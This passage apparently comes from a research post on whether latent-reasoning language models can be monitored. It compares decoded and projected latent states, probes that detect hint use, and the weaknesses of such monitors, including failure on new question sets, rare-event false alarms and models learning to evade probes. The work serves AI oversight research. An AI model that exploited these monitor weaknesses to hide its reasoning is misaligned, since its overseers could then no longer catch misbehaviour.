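One likely reason is that the decoder produces only one equation per state, while projection also lists runners-up. If a state is ambiguous between two results, the top ten tokens can reveal that ambiguity, which a single equation can't. The decoder's equations were also noisy and repetitive. For a problem about ice cream and milk, it produced 2×2=4 and then 4×0.5=2 five times.

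The decoder's text can still contain clues. In another problem, the model must find how many gallons of tea a party started with, and the hint is 12. The decoder begins correctly with 16×2=32 and 6+32=38, then writes 10+12=22 twice and 12+8=20. The 12 may have come from the hint, but the published example doesn't show whether the hint changed the answer.

The ECQA results don't measure how useful readable states would be, because the decoding loss failed to produce them. The decoder had collapsed into phrases such as "People tend to go to a vacation in a house". The arithmetic results are a fairer test, and there the decoding loss brought no clear benefit.

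The three seeds don't cover the original training, so small differences between CODI and SIM-CoT could be due to chance. But the original training can't explain the gap between the decoder and the projection, because both read the same SIM-CoT states.

### From a 1B model to larger systems

Copying a hint takes almost no reasoning. The working-memory argument concerns tasks that a model can't complete without a long chain of intermediate steps, and this test doesn't require one. The arithmetic solutions average about three steps, and the ECQA explanations about two sentences. A latent model could therefore match a written-reasoning model on this test and still be much harder to monitor while planning something over hundreds of steps.

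The good monitors also had labeled examples of the behavior they were meant to detect, which Ferreira and colleagues could produce by running each question with and without the hint. Developers can't produce such examples for a kind of misbehavior they haven't thought of, whereas a person or an off-the-shelf model can notice something unexpected in written reasoning. The sharp drops on SIQA show that trained monitors can fail even when the behavior is the same and only the questions change. Probes also require access to the model's activations, which outside auditors may not have.

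AUROC doesn't account for how rare the behavior is. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of bad actions and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If 10 of 10,000 actions are bad, it will catch 8 of them and raise 999 false alarms.

The behavior was also artificial, because the researchers trained the models to use hints and the models had no incentive to hide that they were using them. Ferreira and colleagues leave open whether the signal in the latent states would survive reinforcement learning, and cite evidence that models can learn to evade both probes and monitors that read text. They suggest setting aside some latent states to be trained directly for monitorability.

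A decoding loss rewards text that matches a reference solution, whether the model used that solution or a hint. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) instead reward written reasoning that carries information about the model's own output, without training against a monitor. This improved monitorability in all three of their test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. A latent version could reward decoded text that predicts the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong, and might work better than a decoding loss.
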